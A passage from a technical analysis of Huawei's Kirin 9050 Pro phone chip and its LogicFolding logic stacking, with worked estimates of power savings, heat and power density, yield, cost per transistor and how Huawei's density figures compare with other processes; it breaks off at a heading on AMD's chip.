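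The higher figure, a 12% saving, fits better with what Huawei says about the wiring. He Tingbo's September article argues that chips use most of their energy to move data, and TrendForce reports her figure for a block of a phone chip as more than 80%. If that energy fell in proportion to the wires, which are about 20% shorter in a typical core, total power would fall by about 16%, so a saving of only 3% would be surprisingly small.

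Folding probably also helped Huawei lower the voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a core can keep its clock speed only if its signals have time to spare, and shorter wires provide some. Bùi also expects the shorter connections to make this possible. But other changes that speed up the critical paths also allow a lower voltage, including the separate adjustment of clock timing that He Tingbo credits with a gain of more than 5%. The 33% therefore can't be attributed entirely to folding or entirely to other changes.

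Geekerwan's tests support the rough size of the saving. At the same frequency, the new chip's CPU drew over 30% less power than the old one's. With all cores working, it was almost exactly as efficient as MediaTek's Dimensity 9400, a 3nm-class chip from 2024. This match is the best outside evidence that the chip is a real advance, because Huawei's process is much older than MediaTek's.

The power saving gets smaller when the core runs at full speed. If, for illustration, the core needed the old 1.1V to reach 3.1GHz, the 13% higher clock would cancel the 12% saving, and the core would draw about as much power as its predecessor. The saving may also be smaller under light loads, when both chips can run slowly at a low voltage.

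Apple is still well ahead in efficiency. A 41% reduction would cut the old core's power draw from 4.5 watts to about 2.7. Apple's efficiency core would then do about 3.2 times as much work for the same energy, down from 5.4 times.

### More circuits at a lower clock

The NPU saves the most power, but mainly by running many more circuits in parallel at a lower clock frequency and voltage. In Huawei's test, it matched the old NPU's 29 trillion operations per second (TOPS) with a 63% lower clock frequency and a voltage of 0.55V instead of 0.85V. At 37% of the old clock speed, it has to do 2.7 times as much work in each cycle, which is why it needs the extra circuits.

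With the number of operations per second fixed, power depends on the energy of each operation, which is proportional to C × V². The lower voltage cuts that energy by 58%:

(0.55 / 0.85)² = 0.42

Huawei reports a 66% power saving, which leaves 34% of the old power. Dividing 0.34 by 0.42, the factor from the lower voltage, gives 0.81, so lower capacitance and other changes reduce the energy of each operation by a further 19%. Shorter wires may explain much of that 19%. Most of the total saving comes from the lower voltage. The circuits Huawei added let the NPU run at a slower clock, which allows the lower voltage. Chip designers have long used extra circuits in this way on flat chips.

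Huawei can also use the additional circuits for speed. Geekerwan measured 67.7 TOPS on the new chip's NPU, 2.3 times the old figure. 快科技 rounds the gain up to about 150%, but it is 133%. An NPU that does 2.7 times as much work per cycle would reach 67.7 TOPS at about 86% of the old clock speed, so Geekerwan's measurement fits Huawei's account well. Geekerwan also says the chip is the first in a phone to run a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which uses only some of those parameters at a time.

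The same trade could explain the 58% cut in the GPU's power that Huawei reports. With twice as many computing units, the GPU can match the old one at half the clock speed. Doubling C and halving f leaves their product unchanged, so the saving depends on the voltage. If the voltage fell in the same proportion as the NPU's, power would fall by the full 58%, even without shorter wires.

### How much is due to folding?

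*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that it raised density by 55% at the same process node while cutting power. But the chip's two dies together contain 72% more silicon than the Kirin 9030 Pro, and much of the improvement in graphics, AI and multi-core work comes from using the extra silicon.

Folding still contributed to this by making room for the extra silicon. The two dies would cover about 241 square millimetres if placed side by side, which is a lot of space in a phone.

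The direct effect of shorter wires is easiest to see in the performance core's clock speed, which rose by 13%, because additional cores can't raise it. If adjusting the clock timing contributed 5%, folding and Huawei's other changes to the core account for about 7%. Huawei may also have used some of the time that folding saved to lower the voltage instead of raising the clock speed.

Jung, Lim and colleagues compared flat and folded versions of one design and found that the folded version used 21% less power. That figure is probably a better guide than Huawei's 41 to 66% to how much power shorter wires can save.

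## Does stacking logic make a chip overheat?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. If two stacked layers of transistors each produced as much heat as they would on a flat chip, twice as much heat would have to escape through every square millimetre.

A chip's junction temperature, the temperature of its transistors, depends largely on power density (power per unit of footprint) and cooling. Designers usually cap it between 85 and 125°C. Hotter chips wear out faster and leak more current, and the leakage produces more heat.

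Heat from the layer farther from the cooler also has to cross the other layer. The temperature difference this causes is

ΔT = q × t / k

Here q is the heat flow per unit area, t is the thickness of the material and k is its thermal conductivity. Silicon conducts heat about 100 times better than the glass that insulates a chip's wires. In an example with illustrative numbers, a busy processor core sends 1 watt through each square millimetre, and crossing 100µm of silicon adds less than 1°C. But face-to-face bonding puts the wiring of both dies, a mixture of glass and copper, between the two layers of transistors. If this mixture has a conductivity of 2 watts per metre per degree, crossing 10µm of it adds 5°C. The bonds are less of an obstacle because copper pads cover a good part of the surface where the dies meet.

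The worst case is two busy blocks directly above each other, because their hot spots add up. Even a careful layout may not prevent a temperature rise. The folded Pentium 4 that Black and colleagues simulated in 2006 used 15% less power than the flat version, but its peak temperature was 14°C higher.

Heat was an obvious objection to LogicFolding. Bernstein's analysts warned that stacking raises power density and risks overheating, Inside Retail reported. Hutcheson blamed heat and cost for the slow progress of stacked logic over five decades, and Caixin named heat as one reason Intel's Lakefield failed. Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, recalled that almost all the doubts at the May conference were about heat, according to Cailian Press.

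### He Tingbo's reply

In her 4 September 2026 paper *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, He Tingbo compares a chip to an office worker who spends more energy on the commute than at the desk. Zhou (2026) explains her argument in detail in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*. About 90% of a typical phone chip's power is dynamic, and in advanced processes the wires use more of that dynamic power than the transistors do. Folding shortens the wires, so the chip produces less heat.

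To manage the heat that remains, she says, Huawei's designers stagger the hot blocks so that they do not lie above one another and put the hottest ones where heat can escape most easily, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026). Geekerwan's teardown is consistent with this, showing the fastest core's execution units mostly above its caches. This arrangement puts the busiest circuits above relatively cool memory and, if most of the heat leaves through the top of the package, gives their heat the shortest way out.

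This is sensible engineering, but it makes the Kirin 9050 Pro an easy test of the overheating objection. The chip shows that Huawei can cool logic stacked on memory. Two layers of busy logic would be harder to cool, and Huawei avoided that arrangement.

The data-movement argument is also weaker for the processor core than it sounds. TrendForce applies the figure of more than 80% for data movement to a block of a phone chip, but 羊城晚报's *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026) uses the same 80% for large AI clusters, where data travels between machines. Tian also linked it to clusters when he discussed the September paper. The share inside a phone chip could be quite different.

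Huawei's measurements suggest that shorter wires directly saved little power in the performance core. In the equal-performance test, the core's clock ran 9% slower than its predecessor's, according to 李. The slower clock and lower voltage together explain nearly all of the 41% power saving. That leaves a reduction of only about 3% in the capacitance charged per clock cycle, when the expected reduction would be 16% if moving data really took 80% of the energy. The 3% figure is imprecise because the voltages are rounded, and the new core does more work in each cycle, which may hide some of the saving.

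### When power falls but power density rises

The paper includes an example that counts against folding. The digital signal processor (DSP), a block that handles streams of data such as sound, used 25% less power after folding, but its footprint shrank by 40%. Its power density therefore rose:

0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25

Huawei reports a rise of 24%, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The block produced less heat in total but released it through a much smaller area.

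Power density falls only if power shrinks by a larger percentage than the footprint does. A block that folds perfectly in half has to save more than half its power, which is hard to achieve by shortening wires. The table compares Huawei's equal-performance results with its flat designs. The NPU's footprint is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Block | Power | Footprint | Power density |
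|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | −66% | +26% | −73% |
| CPU performance core | −41% | −37.5% | −5.6% |
| DSP, 2026 | −25% | −40% | +24% |
| DSP, 2027 redesign | −47% | Not given | Below the flat design |

The NPU has by far the best result, but it is also larger than before because Huawei replaced one large core and two efficient cores with four large ones.

The performance core is a better test, because its footprint shrank a lot, and its margin is thin. Zhou gives a second result for the core, a power saving of only 23% in the Geekbench 6 test. If the footprint is the same, power density in that test rose by 23%:

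0.77 / 0.625 = 1.23

Huawei says the redesigned DSP in its 2027 chip uses 47% less power than the flat version and has a lower power density. If its footprint is still 60% of the flat version's, its power density would be about 12% lower. But the redesign could have used some of the area that folding saved, and the published figures do not show how much. Phones with the 2027 chip are not on sale yet, so outsiders cannot check the result.

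He Tingbo concludes that designers can choose a circuit's power density, and that stacking does not inevitably raise it. The DSP supports this, though keeping power density low may take more area, and saving area is one of the main reasons to fold a circuit. Zhou also reports her argument that a stack can have a lower power density by volume, because its heat is spread over several layers. This is less convincing because the layers are only micrometres apart, while a block can be a millimetre or more across, so nearly all the heat still has to leave through the same footprint.

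### How hot does the chip get?

Power density is only a stand-in for temperature. A small hot block loses some of its heat sideways into the cooler silicon around it, so a 24% rise in the DSP's power density might barely matter. But averaging power density over a large block can hide a dangerous hot spot. He Tingbo says that the junction temperature and the location of the hot spots matter more than the total heat.

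ChinaXiv's listing for He's September paper mentions temperature measurements of the NPU, GPU and CPU at equal performance. Zhou, 李 and the business news service Yicai report the paper's power figures in detail but give no chip temperatures. According to the Economic Observer, Huawei's July test was run at an ambient temperature of 25°C, and a phone in a pocket or in summer sun starts from a higher temperature.

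In outside testing, Geekerwan measured a steady frame rate in *Genshin Impact*, which offers some reassurance because a badly overheating chip could not have sustained it. Tian told Shanghai Securities News that phone makers, suppliers of cooling materials and independent laboratories need common tests for power density and junction temperature. Such tests would be especially useful for stacked chips, because total power is no longer a good guide to how hard they are to cool.

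### Spending the saving on speed

All of Huawei's power savings come from running the new chip no faster than the old one. He Tingbo calls τ a law about time, not energy, and warns that a chip could end up using more power if its designers use all the time they save to raise its frequency.

The performance core shows how large the effect could be. Huawei measured its top speed of 3.1GHz at 1.1V, the same voltage as the old core's. With 3% less capacitance and a 13% faster clock, the new core would draw about 10% more power than the old one. Its footprint is 37.5% smaller, so its power density would be

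0.97 × 1.13 / 0.625 = 1.75

times the old core's. This rough estimate ignores leakage, but it turns a reduction of 5.6% into an increase of about 75%. A phone can tolerate that for the second or two it takes to open an app. In a long game it would have to slow down sooner.

At its full speed of about 70 TOPS, the NPU runs at 0.7V, still below its predecessor's 0.85V. Zhou mentions this speed alongside the 66% power saving, but the saving applies only at 29 TOPS. By the same method, the NPU at full speed would draw about a third more power than its predecessor, with a power density about 5% higher, but it would do 2.4 times the work.

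He Tingbo's reply therefore shows that a folded chip need not run hotter than a flat one. Stacking is still a thermal disadvantage when both chips use the same power, and she accepts that heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper one. Her July paper described heat as a key challenge for LogicFolding, according to ZeR0.

### Three or four layers

Huawei plans to move from two layers to three, four or more over the next decade. The temperature difference within the stack grows faster than the number of layers, because heat from the bottom layer has to cross every boundary above it. If n identical layers each produce q watts per square millimetre, and each boundary adds R degrees for every watt per square millimetre that crosses it, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

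ΔT = R × q × n(n − 1) / 2

If each layer produces 1 watt per square millimetre, and each boundary adds 5°C for every watt per square millimetre crossing it, as above, the bottom layer is 5°C hotter than the top with two layers, 15°C with three and 30°C with four. The top layer gets hotter too, because with four layers the cooler has to remove four times as much heat through the same area.

Designers can avoid the worst overheating by using most of the extra layers for memory or by running the logic more slowly. They can also add copper columns that only carry heat, though these take space from circuits. Huawei wrote in its July paper that bonding at lower temperatures will make more layers possible by easing the limits on heat. Those limits apply during manufacturing, when heat can damage finished layers, so bonding at lower temperatures does not cool the chip in use.

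### From a few watts to hundreds

A phone chip is a relatively easy place to start stacking logic because it can draw only a few watts for long. The phone has no fan, and its case must not get too hot to hold. Spread over the Kirin 9050 Pro's footprint, 5 watts is about 0.04 watts per square millimetre, which is low enough that stacking matters mainly at hot spots. Reducing the chip's total power directly helps keep the case cool.

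AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts and can run near full power for days. Yicai reports that Huawei expects to bring LogicFolding to its Ascend accelerators around 2030. A flat accelerator drawing 600 watts over 800 square millimetres would average 0.75 watts per square millimetre, about 18 times the phone chip's average. If its cooling system let the chip warm by 30°C for each watt per square millimetre, the chip would run about 23°C above the coolant. Stacking two such layers in the same footprint would raise that to 45°C, and the layer farther from the cooler would be about 4°C hotter still. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the main difficulty is getting twice the heat out of the package, rather than moving it between the layers.

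Lower voltage can also help here, because AI work divides easily among many circuits. If frequency falls in proportion to voltage, dynamic power falls with the cube of the voltage. Each layer could then use half the power at about 79% of its original speed. Together, the two layers would do 59% more work than the flat chip for the same total heat. That is well short of double the work, even with twice the transistors, and the gain disappears if the chip already runs near its lowest workable voltage.

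AMD's MI350X, a stacked accelerator, can be cooled at around 1,000 watts, but its computing dies sit on top, close to the cooler. Stacking two layers of busy logic may require better cooling. A brokerage analyst told the Economic Observer that TSMC is developing a system that combines liquid cooling with diamond, which conducts heat very well, for production in 2028 or 2029. The analyst considers Huawei ahead in managing heat, but Huawei's published methods mostly concern voltage and layout, and its measurements come from a phone chip.

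An accelerator designer can also place two dies side by side, each in direct contact with the cooler, because a server has room that a phone lacks. Folding them would halve that contact area, so it would have to save enough time and energy in the wires to make up for the loss.

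## What do yield and cost do to the plan?

A folded chip works only if both of its dies work and the connections between them do too. Its yield is therefore a product:

Y = Y_upper × Y_lower × Y_bonding

Dies mostly fail because of small defects, such as a speck of dust or a broken line in the pattern. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish its defect rates, so the table uses three illustrative ones. The flat die is the size of the Kirin 9030 Pro and the others are the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's dies. The figures for two and three layers assume that bonding never fails.

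| Fatal defects per cm² | Flat die, 140mm² | One die, 120.65mm² | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 79% | 62% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 30% | 16% |

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each of the new dies yields slightly better than the old one because it is smaller, but only 62% of the pairs work. With a third layer, more than half of the chips fail. To keep the yield at 62% with three layers, SMIC would have to cut its defect rate by a third.

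A single flat die of 241mm², the combined area of the two layers, would also yield 62%, so stacking itself doesn't cause this loss. Folding adds only the bonding losses to those of a flat chip with the same circuits. But it removes the chance, available with two separate dies, to discard a bad die before joining it to a good one.

### Good dies bonded to bad ones

The July revision of He's paper lists wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding among its keywords. This method bonds each die on one wafer to whichever die lies opposite it on the other. In the example with 0.2 defects, about 34 of every 100 pairs combine a good die with a bad one, and the good die is wasted.

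The alternative is die-to-wafer bonding, in which manufacturers test both wafers, cut one into dies, and place its good dies only on good positions on the other. The same two wafers would then give 79 working chips per 100 positions instead of 62. TSMC attaches AMD's V-Cache dies this way.

Huawei has a good reason to accept the waste, because wafer bonding aligns every pair of dies at once, which makes a pitch of 1.5µm much easier to reach. A 300mm wafer has room for about 525 dies of this size. Placing them one at a time is slow, and each placement has its own alignment error. Sawing the wafer first also leaves particles on surfaces that have to be almost perfectly clean.

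Multiplying the wafers' yields may overstate the loss. Defects tend to cluster, often near the edge of the wafer, so bad dies line up with other bad dies more often than they would by chance. Manufacturers can also test wafers before bonding and pair those whose bad dies overlap.

The lower die probably helps yield as well. The teardowns suggest that it is mostly cache and that SMIC makes it on N+2, which has been in production since at least 2023. Designers normally give memory arrays spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones. If only half as many defects were fatal on the lower die as on the upper one, the yield in the example would rise from 62% to 70%.

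### What can go wrong in the bonding

Bonding can also ruin a pair of good dies. The films on a finished wafer pull on the silicon and warp it slightly, and flattening the wafer shifts its pads sideways. Uneven polishing breaks connections too, because facing pads never meet if the copper is too low, and the insulators cannot touch if it sticks up.

A particle trapped between the wafers holds them apart over an area much larger than itself. A gap 100µm across would break about 3,500 bonds.

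Manufacturers then thin one of the wafers, which is risky because both are already finished. Breaking a bonded pair at this point destroys about 1,050 dies. The copper in the TSVs adds stress whenever the stack heats or cools. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) lists this stress among the main manufacturing challenges.

Some pairs fail even though nothing is broken, because the transistors and wires on the two wafers do not match well enough. According to He Tingbo's May paper, this mostly affects the clock network and the margin that stops signals from arriving too early. If the mismatch only slows a chip, Huawei can sell it at a lower clock speed, but it may have to scrap a chip whose signals arrive too early. He Tingbo's proposed remedies include circuits that compensate for the mismatch.

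### What does "~100%" refer to?

The May paper gives LogicFolding's yield as "~100% with smart redundancy". The main text lists this figure among the bonding requirements, next to pitch and alignment accuracy, so it almost certainly describes the vertical connections and not whole chips. For 99% of whole chips to work, the defect rate would have to be about 0.004 per square centimetre, a fiftieth of the rate in the example.

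Redundancy means adding spare connections. A test after bonding finds the broken ones, and switches on the chip reroute their signals through the spares.

He Tingbo says that fewer than 100 in a million TSVs fail, and that 99.9% of those can be repaired. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs in the chip, so at the upper limit an average of about eight would fail per chip. If a chip needed every TSV, almost no chip would work without spares. After repairs, an average of 0.008 failures per chip would remain, and more than 99% of chips would have none. The "~100%" figure is therefore believable for the TSVs.

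The hybrid bonds are a harder case because there are so many more of them, and the paper doesn't give their failure rate. If 100 in every million failed, each chip would have an average of 500 broken bonds among the 5 million that carry signals. Repairing 99.9% of those would still leave about 39% of chips with at least one fault. For 99% of chips to be free of these faults at the same repair rate, no more than about two bonds in a million could fail. TrendForce reports that test chips for the 2027 Kirin already have more than 100 million bonds. If the share that carries signals stays the same, each bond will have to be about twice as reliable to reach that 99%.

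Spare connections also can't compensate for a defect in the logic. If a speck of dust ruins an adder on the upper die, joining the two wafers well won't fix it.

### Better than the old chip?

More importantly, He Tingbo also said that the new chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's, Caixin reported in June. She seems to mean the yield of whole chips, and an improvement is surprising for a chip with 72% more silicon.

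By the formula above, two layers can match the old chip's yield only if their average defect rate is 42% lower. If bonding ruins 5% of the pairs, the rate has to be 53% lower in the example. This is possible because N+3 was a new process in 2025, and defect rates usually fall quickly in a process's first years. An older process and repairable memory on the lower die would help too.

But she made the statement about three months before the first phones went on sale. Her May paper listed the chip as working silicon, not in mass production, so the yield may come from a small number of wafers. She may also have been comparing it with the Kirin 9030 Pro's yield at the same early stage, which would be easier to beat. She gave no percentage for either chip, and a yield slightly better than 40% is still poor.

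Outside evidence about SMIC's defect rate comes mainly from larger chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that N+3 would give low yields for data-centre AI chips because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. The research group Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank its AI logic dies from about 665mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400mm² in the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield as it came to rely more on SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, that change would raise die yield from 26% to 45%.

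Neither source contradicts He Tingbo, since a process can work well for phone chips and badly for dies three to five times as large. But the sources make it unlikely that SMIC's defect rate is low enough for doubling the layers to make little difference.

### Why only the most expensive phones have it

Huawei has put the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its top models. The online analyst @Taog_1575 sees this as a sign of trouble in the packaging, including bonding, IT之家 reports. He argues that each die should yield better than the larger Kirin 9030 Pro, so if Huawei is still rationing the chip, the overall packaging yield may be low. In May, Bernstein's *Huawei's Tau (τ) Law, another DeepSeek moment* (Lin, Ma and Cui, 2026) named yield and cost as possible barriers to adoption. After the launch, Bernstein still described yield as a challenge for mass production.

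The restriction has other possible explanations. Phone makers often reserve their best chip for their most expensive models. Huawei may also be short of wafers. In the example with 0.2 defects, one wafer gives about 340 working flat chips, while a pair of wafers gives about 324 folded ones. Each working folded chip therefore uses about 2.1 times as much wafer capacity as a flat one, even if the bonding is perfect.

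Huawei's own comments are consistent with a chip shortage. Yu Chengdong, its consumer device chief, said he hopes China's chip capacity will keep growing so that Huawei can make more advanced products for customers at home and abroad, according to 快科技. But a slow start may also have been planned. At the May keynote, Huawei said it expected many of its bonding and TSV techniques to enter wider production only from 2027, Silicon Semiconductor reported. Outsiders can't easily tell a wafer shortage from a low yield, because both leave Huawei with too few chips.

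Sales figures could narrow this down, but few are available. The technology site tbreak relays a report that preorders for the Mate XT 2 passed one million, though that figure doesn't show how many shipped and covers just one of the phones. Making a million folded chips would take about 6,200 wafers at the yield in the example, compared with about 2,900 for a million flat ones. As of early December 2026, neither Huawei nor SMIC has published a yield for the chip, and no outside analyst appears to have estimated it. The best sign of a good yield would be Huawei using the chip in its cheaper phones.

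Intel's stacked processor Lakefield also appeared in very few products and was gone from the market by 2021. Caixin blames its failure on heat and yield in one place, and on heat and cost in another. Yield and cost are hard to separate, because a low yield raises the cost of each working chip. But Lakefield is a weak guide to Huawei's prospects, because its solder bumps fail in different ways from copper pads, and Intel later used the same family of stacking methods widely.

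### The price of a second wafer

He Tingbo calls her roadmap "economically viable" but gives no costs. Her density figures and the measured die sizes allow a rough estimate.

Huawei puts the rise in density at 55%, but its figures of 155 million and 238 million transistors per square millimetre work out to 53.5%. The chip's footprint shrank by 14%, so the total number of transistors should have risen by about 32%. The chip uses 72% more silicon, which means that each transistor now takes up about 30% more of it:

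1.72 / 1.32 = 1.30

This is only approximate, because Huawei calculates density from the dimensions of its circuits and does not count the transistors.

The second wafer is probably cheaper than the first. N+3's finest wires need quadruple patterning, but measurements by Ahmad and Wagner imply that N+2's are about 40nm apart, which is wide enough for double patterning. But Huawei also has to pay for the bonding, thinning and TSVs.

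Suppose an N+3 wafer costs 100 units, an N+2 wafer costs 80, and joining them costs another 20. These prices are invented to show how cost depends on yield. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a working folded chip costs 2.1 times as much as a working flat one, or about 60% more per transistor. If the two chips have about the same yield, as He Tingbo says, the folded chip still costs 1.7 times as much, or about 30% more per transistor.

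Her paper complains that the cost per transistor has stopped falling at the most advanced nodes. On these assumptions, folding makes it rise.

The cost of the bonding itself is harder to estimate. Ian Cutress, who had seen hybrid bonding equipment from ASML at a trade show, said that bonding takes ten times as much energy per square centimetre as leading-edge EUV manufacturing does for 2nm transistors. He expects this to slow production and make good yields harder to achieve, according to Zafar. It is unclear whether he was comparing bonding with a single EUV exposure or with all the exposures a wafer needs, which matters because a two-layer chip is bonded only once. High energy use also need not limit a factory's output, because much of the heating takes place after the wafers are joined, in furnaces that can hold many of them at a time.

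He Tingbo writes that depreciation of EUV machines dominates the cost of a wafer made with them. Huawei avoids that expense, but SMIC's multi-patterning adds the cost of extra masks and steps, and a folded chip needs two wafers made this way. Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 already costs more than TSMC's N6, although the two have similar densities.

Huawei cannot buy EUV wafers, so the more useful comparison is with SMIC's next step, the hypothetical N+4. Ahmad and Wagner's estimate implies about 22% more transistors per wafer. With the invented prices above, and leaving yield aside, folding would be the cheaper way to add transistors only if an N+4 wafer cost more than about 158 units. That 58% increase would be steep for one generation, even with more layers that need quadruple patterning.

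Shrinking would probably still be cheaper per transistor than folding if N+4 were ready and had decent yield, but it would add much less density. The next step, N+5, might require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner expect this to add steps for thinning wafers and aligning patterns on the back, so a single-layer chip would take on some of the same manufacturing risks as a folded one.

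Huawei has not passed the extra cost on to buyers of its tri-fold phone, the Mate XT 2, which went on sale at the same price as its predecessor (Gao and Chen, 2026, *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro at unchanged price*). The unchanged price is weak evidence of what the chip costs, because the processor is a small part of the price of such an expensive phone. Huawei would find it much harder to absorb a doubling of the processor's cost in a cheaper phone.

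## What does "1.4nm-equivalent density" mean?

Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors by the chip's footprint, the area it covers when seen from above. A folded chip uses silicon from two wafers, but its footprint includes the area of only one, so the second layer raises the density even if no transistor gets smaller.

The 2031 target uses the same method. Some sources, including TechNode (2026), write 1.4nm as 14 ångströms (often shortened to 14A). An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.

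According to Zafar, Ian Cutress said that Huawei measures density as an urban planner would, while the rest of the chip industry measures it as a builder would. He gave the example of a three-bedroom bungalow that gains a second storey with three more bedrooms. A planner would say the density has increased because the same plot now holds six bedrooms, but a builder would say it hasn't because each bedroom still takes up as much floor space as before.

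The industry rarely had to choose between measuring density by footprint and by silicon area, because almost every chip had a single layer of transistors, so the two areas were the same. In *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, Nenni relays remarks in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that stacking can double, triple or even quadruple the number of transistors without shrinking them. The description of Cutress's video on the subject, included on the same page, accuses Huawei of "calculating transistor density wrong".

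Huawei's density figure uses a different convention, so calling it wrong would be too strong, but Huawei could have explained it better. In her May paper, He Tingbo gives a formula for a single layer but doesn't explain how she combined two.

### Where the 155 comes from

Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows of equal height. Along each row, every gate line crosses two transistors, one of each electrical type. A rectangle one gate pitch wide and one cell high therefore holds two transistors, which gives Huawei's formula:

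density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57nm and a cell height of 228nm on SMIC's N+3, the process used for the Kirin 9030 Pro. A rectangle with those dimensions covers 12,996 square nanometres and holds two transistors, so about 154 million transistors fit in a square millimetre, compared with Huawei's figure of 155 million.

The formula also works for the older N+2 process. Its cells are 252nm high and its gate pitch works out at about 63nm, which gives 126 million. Huawei's roadmap lists the same figure for its 2023 and 2024 chips, according to KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026). (The 1.5μm in the headline is the spacing of the bonds, not a process node.) Huawei's starting point is therefore sound, and others can check it with an electron microscope.

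But the result is an upper limit, because it assumes that transistors fill every gate pitch of every row. Real cells need gaps between them, and designers leave some of the area empty to fit the wires. He Tingbo puts the area utilisation of Kirin chips at 68%, which would reduce 155 million to about 105 million.

Manufacturers' processes are more often compared by the Bohr density, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr. It is a weighted average of two common cells: 60% for a simple gate with two inputs, called a NAND2, and 40% for a scan flip-flop, a register with extra circuitry for testing. A NAND2 has four transistors. They would fit into two gate pitches, but the cell takes up a third to separate it from its neighbour. On N+3 its density is

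4 / (3 × 57nm × 228nm) = 102.6 million per mm²

Flip-flops pack their transistors more tightly. Ahmad and Wagner's overall figure implies about 129.6 million for them:

0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4

For a single layer of the same process, Huawei's formula gives 155 and the Bohr measure gives 113.4. Both the formula and the second layer inflate Huawei's figures relative to most published ones.

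The first of these is easy to correct. Huawei's formula gives a density for N+3 that is 1.357 times the Bohr density, and the ratio is the same for TSMC's N6 and N3. Dividing a Huawei figure by 1.357 therefore makes it comparable with other companies' processes, as long as the comparison accounts for the footprint method.

### Why two layers do not give twice the density

The Kirin 9050 Pro raised Huawei's figure from 155 million to 238 million, an increase of 53.5%. 凤凰网科技 reported that by November, Huawei was using 53.5% instead of the rounded 55%.

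Two full layers of N+3 logic would have scored 310. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the lower die, which the teardowns attribute to the less dense N+2. If so, the most that the two layers could reach is

155 + 126 = 281

or 81% more than the flat chip.

The empty rings around the through-silicon vias also take up room, about 8% of the lower die by Geekerwan's estimate. If that is right, they reduce the density by another 10 million transistors per square millimetre, to about 271 million.

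That is still 33 million more than Huawei reports. Huawei folded only selected paths and, according to Downing, put mostly cache and I/O on the lower die. I/O circuits need large transistors, and the formula for logic cells doesn't apply to memory. If the upper die contributes its full density, the lower one contributes 83 million, about two-thirds of what N+2 logic could provide.

Huawei may instead have calculated the 238 million figure from how much its blocks shrank. The performance core now covers 62.5% of its old footprint. If it had the same number of transistors as before, its density would be 155 million / 0.625, or 248 million, which is also close to the reported figure. Either way, the 238 million figure describes the chip's layout and is not a count of its transistors.

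Each of the new chip's two layers averages 119 million by Huawei's formula, 23% less than the single layer of the chip it replaced. The builder in Cutress's comparison would call that a fall in density.

IT之家 quotes He Tingbo as saying that the 53.5% gain equals everything Huawei gained from shrinking in the previous three years. Her own roadmap makes folding look better than that, because it shows density rising only 23% from 2023 to 2025, from 126 to 155 million. At that pace, a 53.5% gain would have taken about four years.

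### The target in other companies' terms

Huawei wants to exceed 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Dividing by 1.357 gives a Bohr density of about 295 million, the figure that Ahmad and Wagner use for 2031.

The table lists the density of Huawei's chips and some competing processes on both scales, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Where a source gives only one figure, the other is calculated from the formulas above.

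| Process or chip | Layers | Huawei's formula | Bohr density |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | One | 126 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | One | 146 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030 Pro) | One | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Two | 238 | 175 |
| TSMC N3, densest cells | One | 291 | 215 |
| Huawei's plan for 2030 | Stacked | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | Stacked | Over 400 | Over 295 |
| AMD MI450X | Two | 625 | 460 |

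The N3 figures come from *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (Kurnal, 2025), which lists a gate pitch of 48nm and a cell height of 143nm for the process's densest cells. Huawei's 238 can't be compared directly with the 215 usually given for N3, because the two numbers use different scales. On the same scale, the Kirin has 175, or 18% less than N3, even with both layers counted. By this measure, Huawei will match N3 in 2030. MediaTek was already selling phone chips made on N3 in 2024.

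TechSoda makes a similar mistake in its account of the July paper, saying that the Kirin 9030 Pro's transistor density is 10% higher than that of Intel's Panther Lake. The 10% is the difference between the two chips' tightest wires, and SMIC's process is less dense than Intel's.

The Kirin 9050 Pro compares better with N5, TSMC's 5nm process. N5 has a Bohr density of about 138 million, and the Kirin exceeds that by 27%. It is the first Kirin chip made by SMIC that is denser, by footprint, than the process Huawei lost access to in 2020.

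Ahmad and Wagner treat 295 million as equivalent to 14A, a 1.4nm process. Their figure for AMD's stacked chip, discussed below, implies about 245 million for TSMC's N2, the 2nm generation before A14. A density of 295 million would be 20% higher, which is a reasonable guess for one generation, since the step from N+2 to N+3 was 22%. If Huawei passes 400 million by its own formula, the "1.4nm-equivalent" label will be fair as a description of footprint.

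Like Huawei, IBM has used a nanometre label for a technology that stacks two wafers. It announced this "0.7nm-class" technology in June 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology*. IBM promised up to 50% more performance and 70% better energy efficiency than its own 2nm-class technology, whereas Huawei's "1.4nm" refers only to density.

### AMD's chip by the same method

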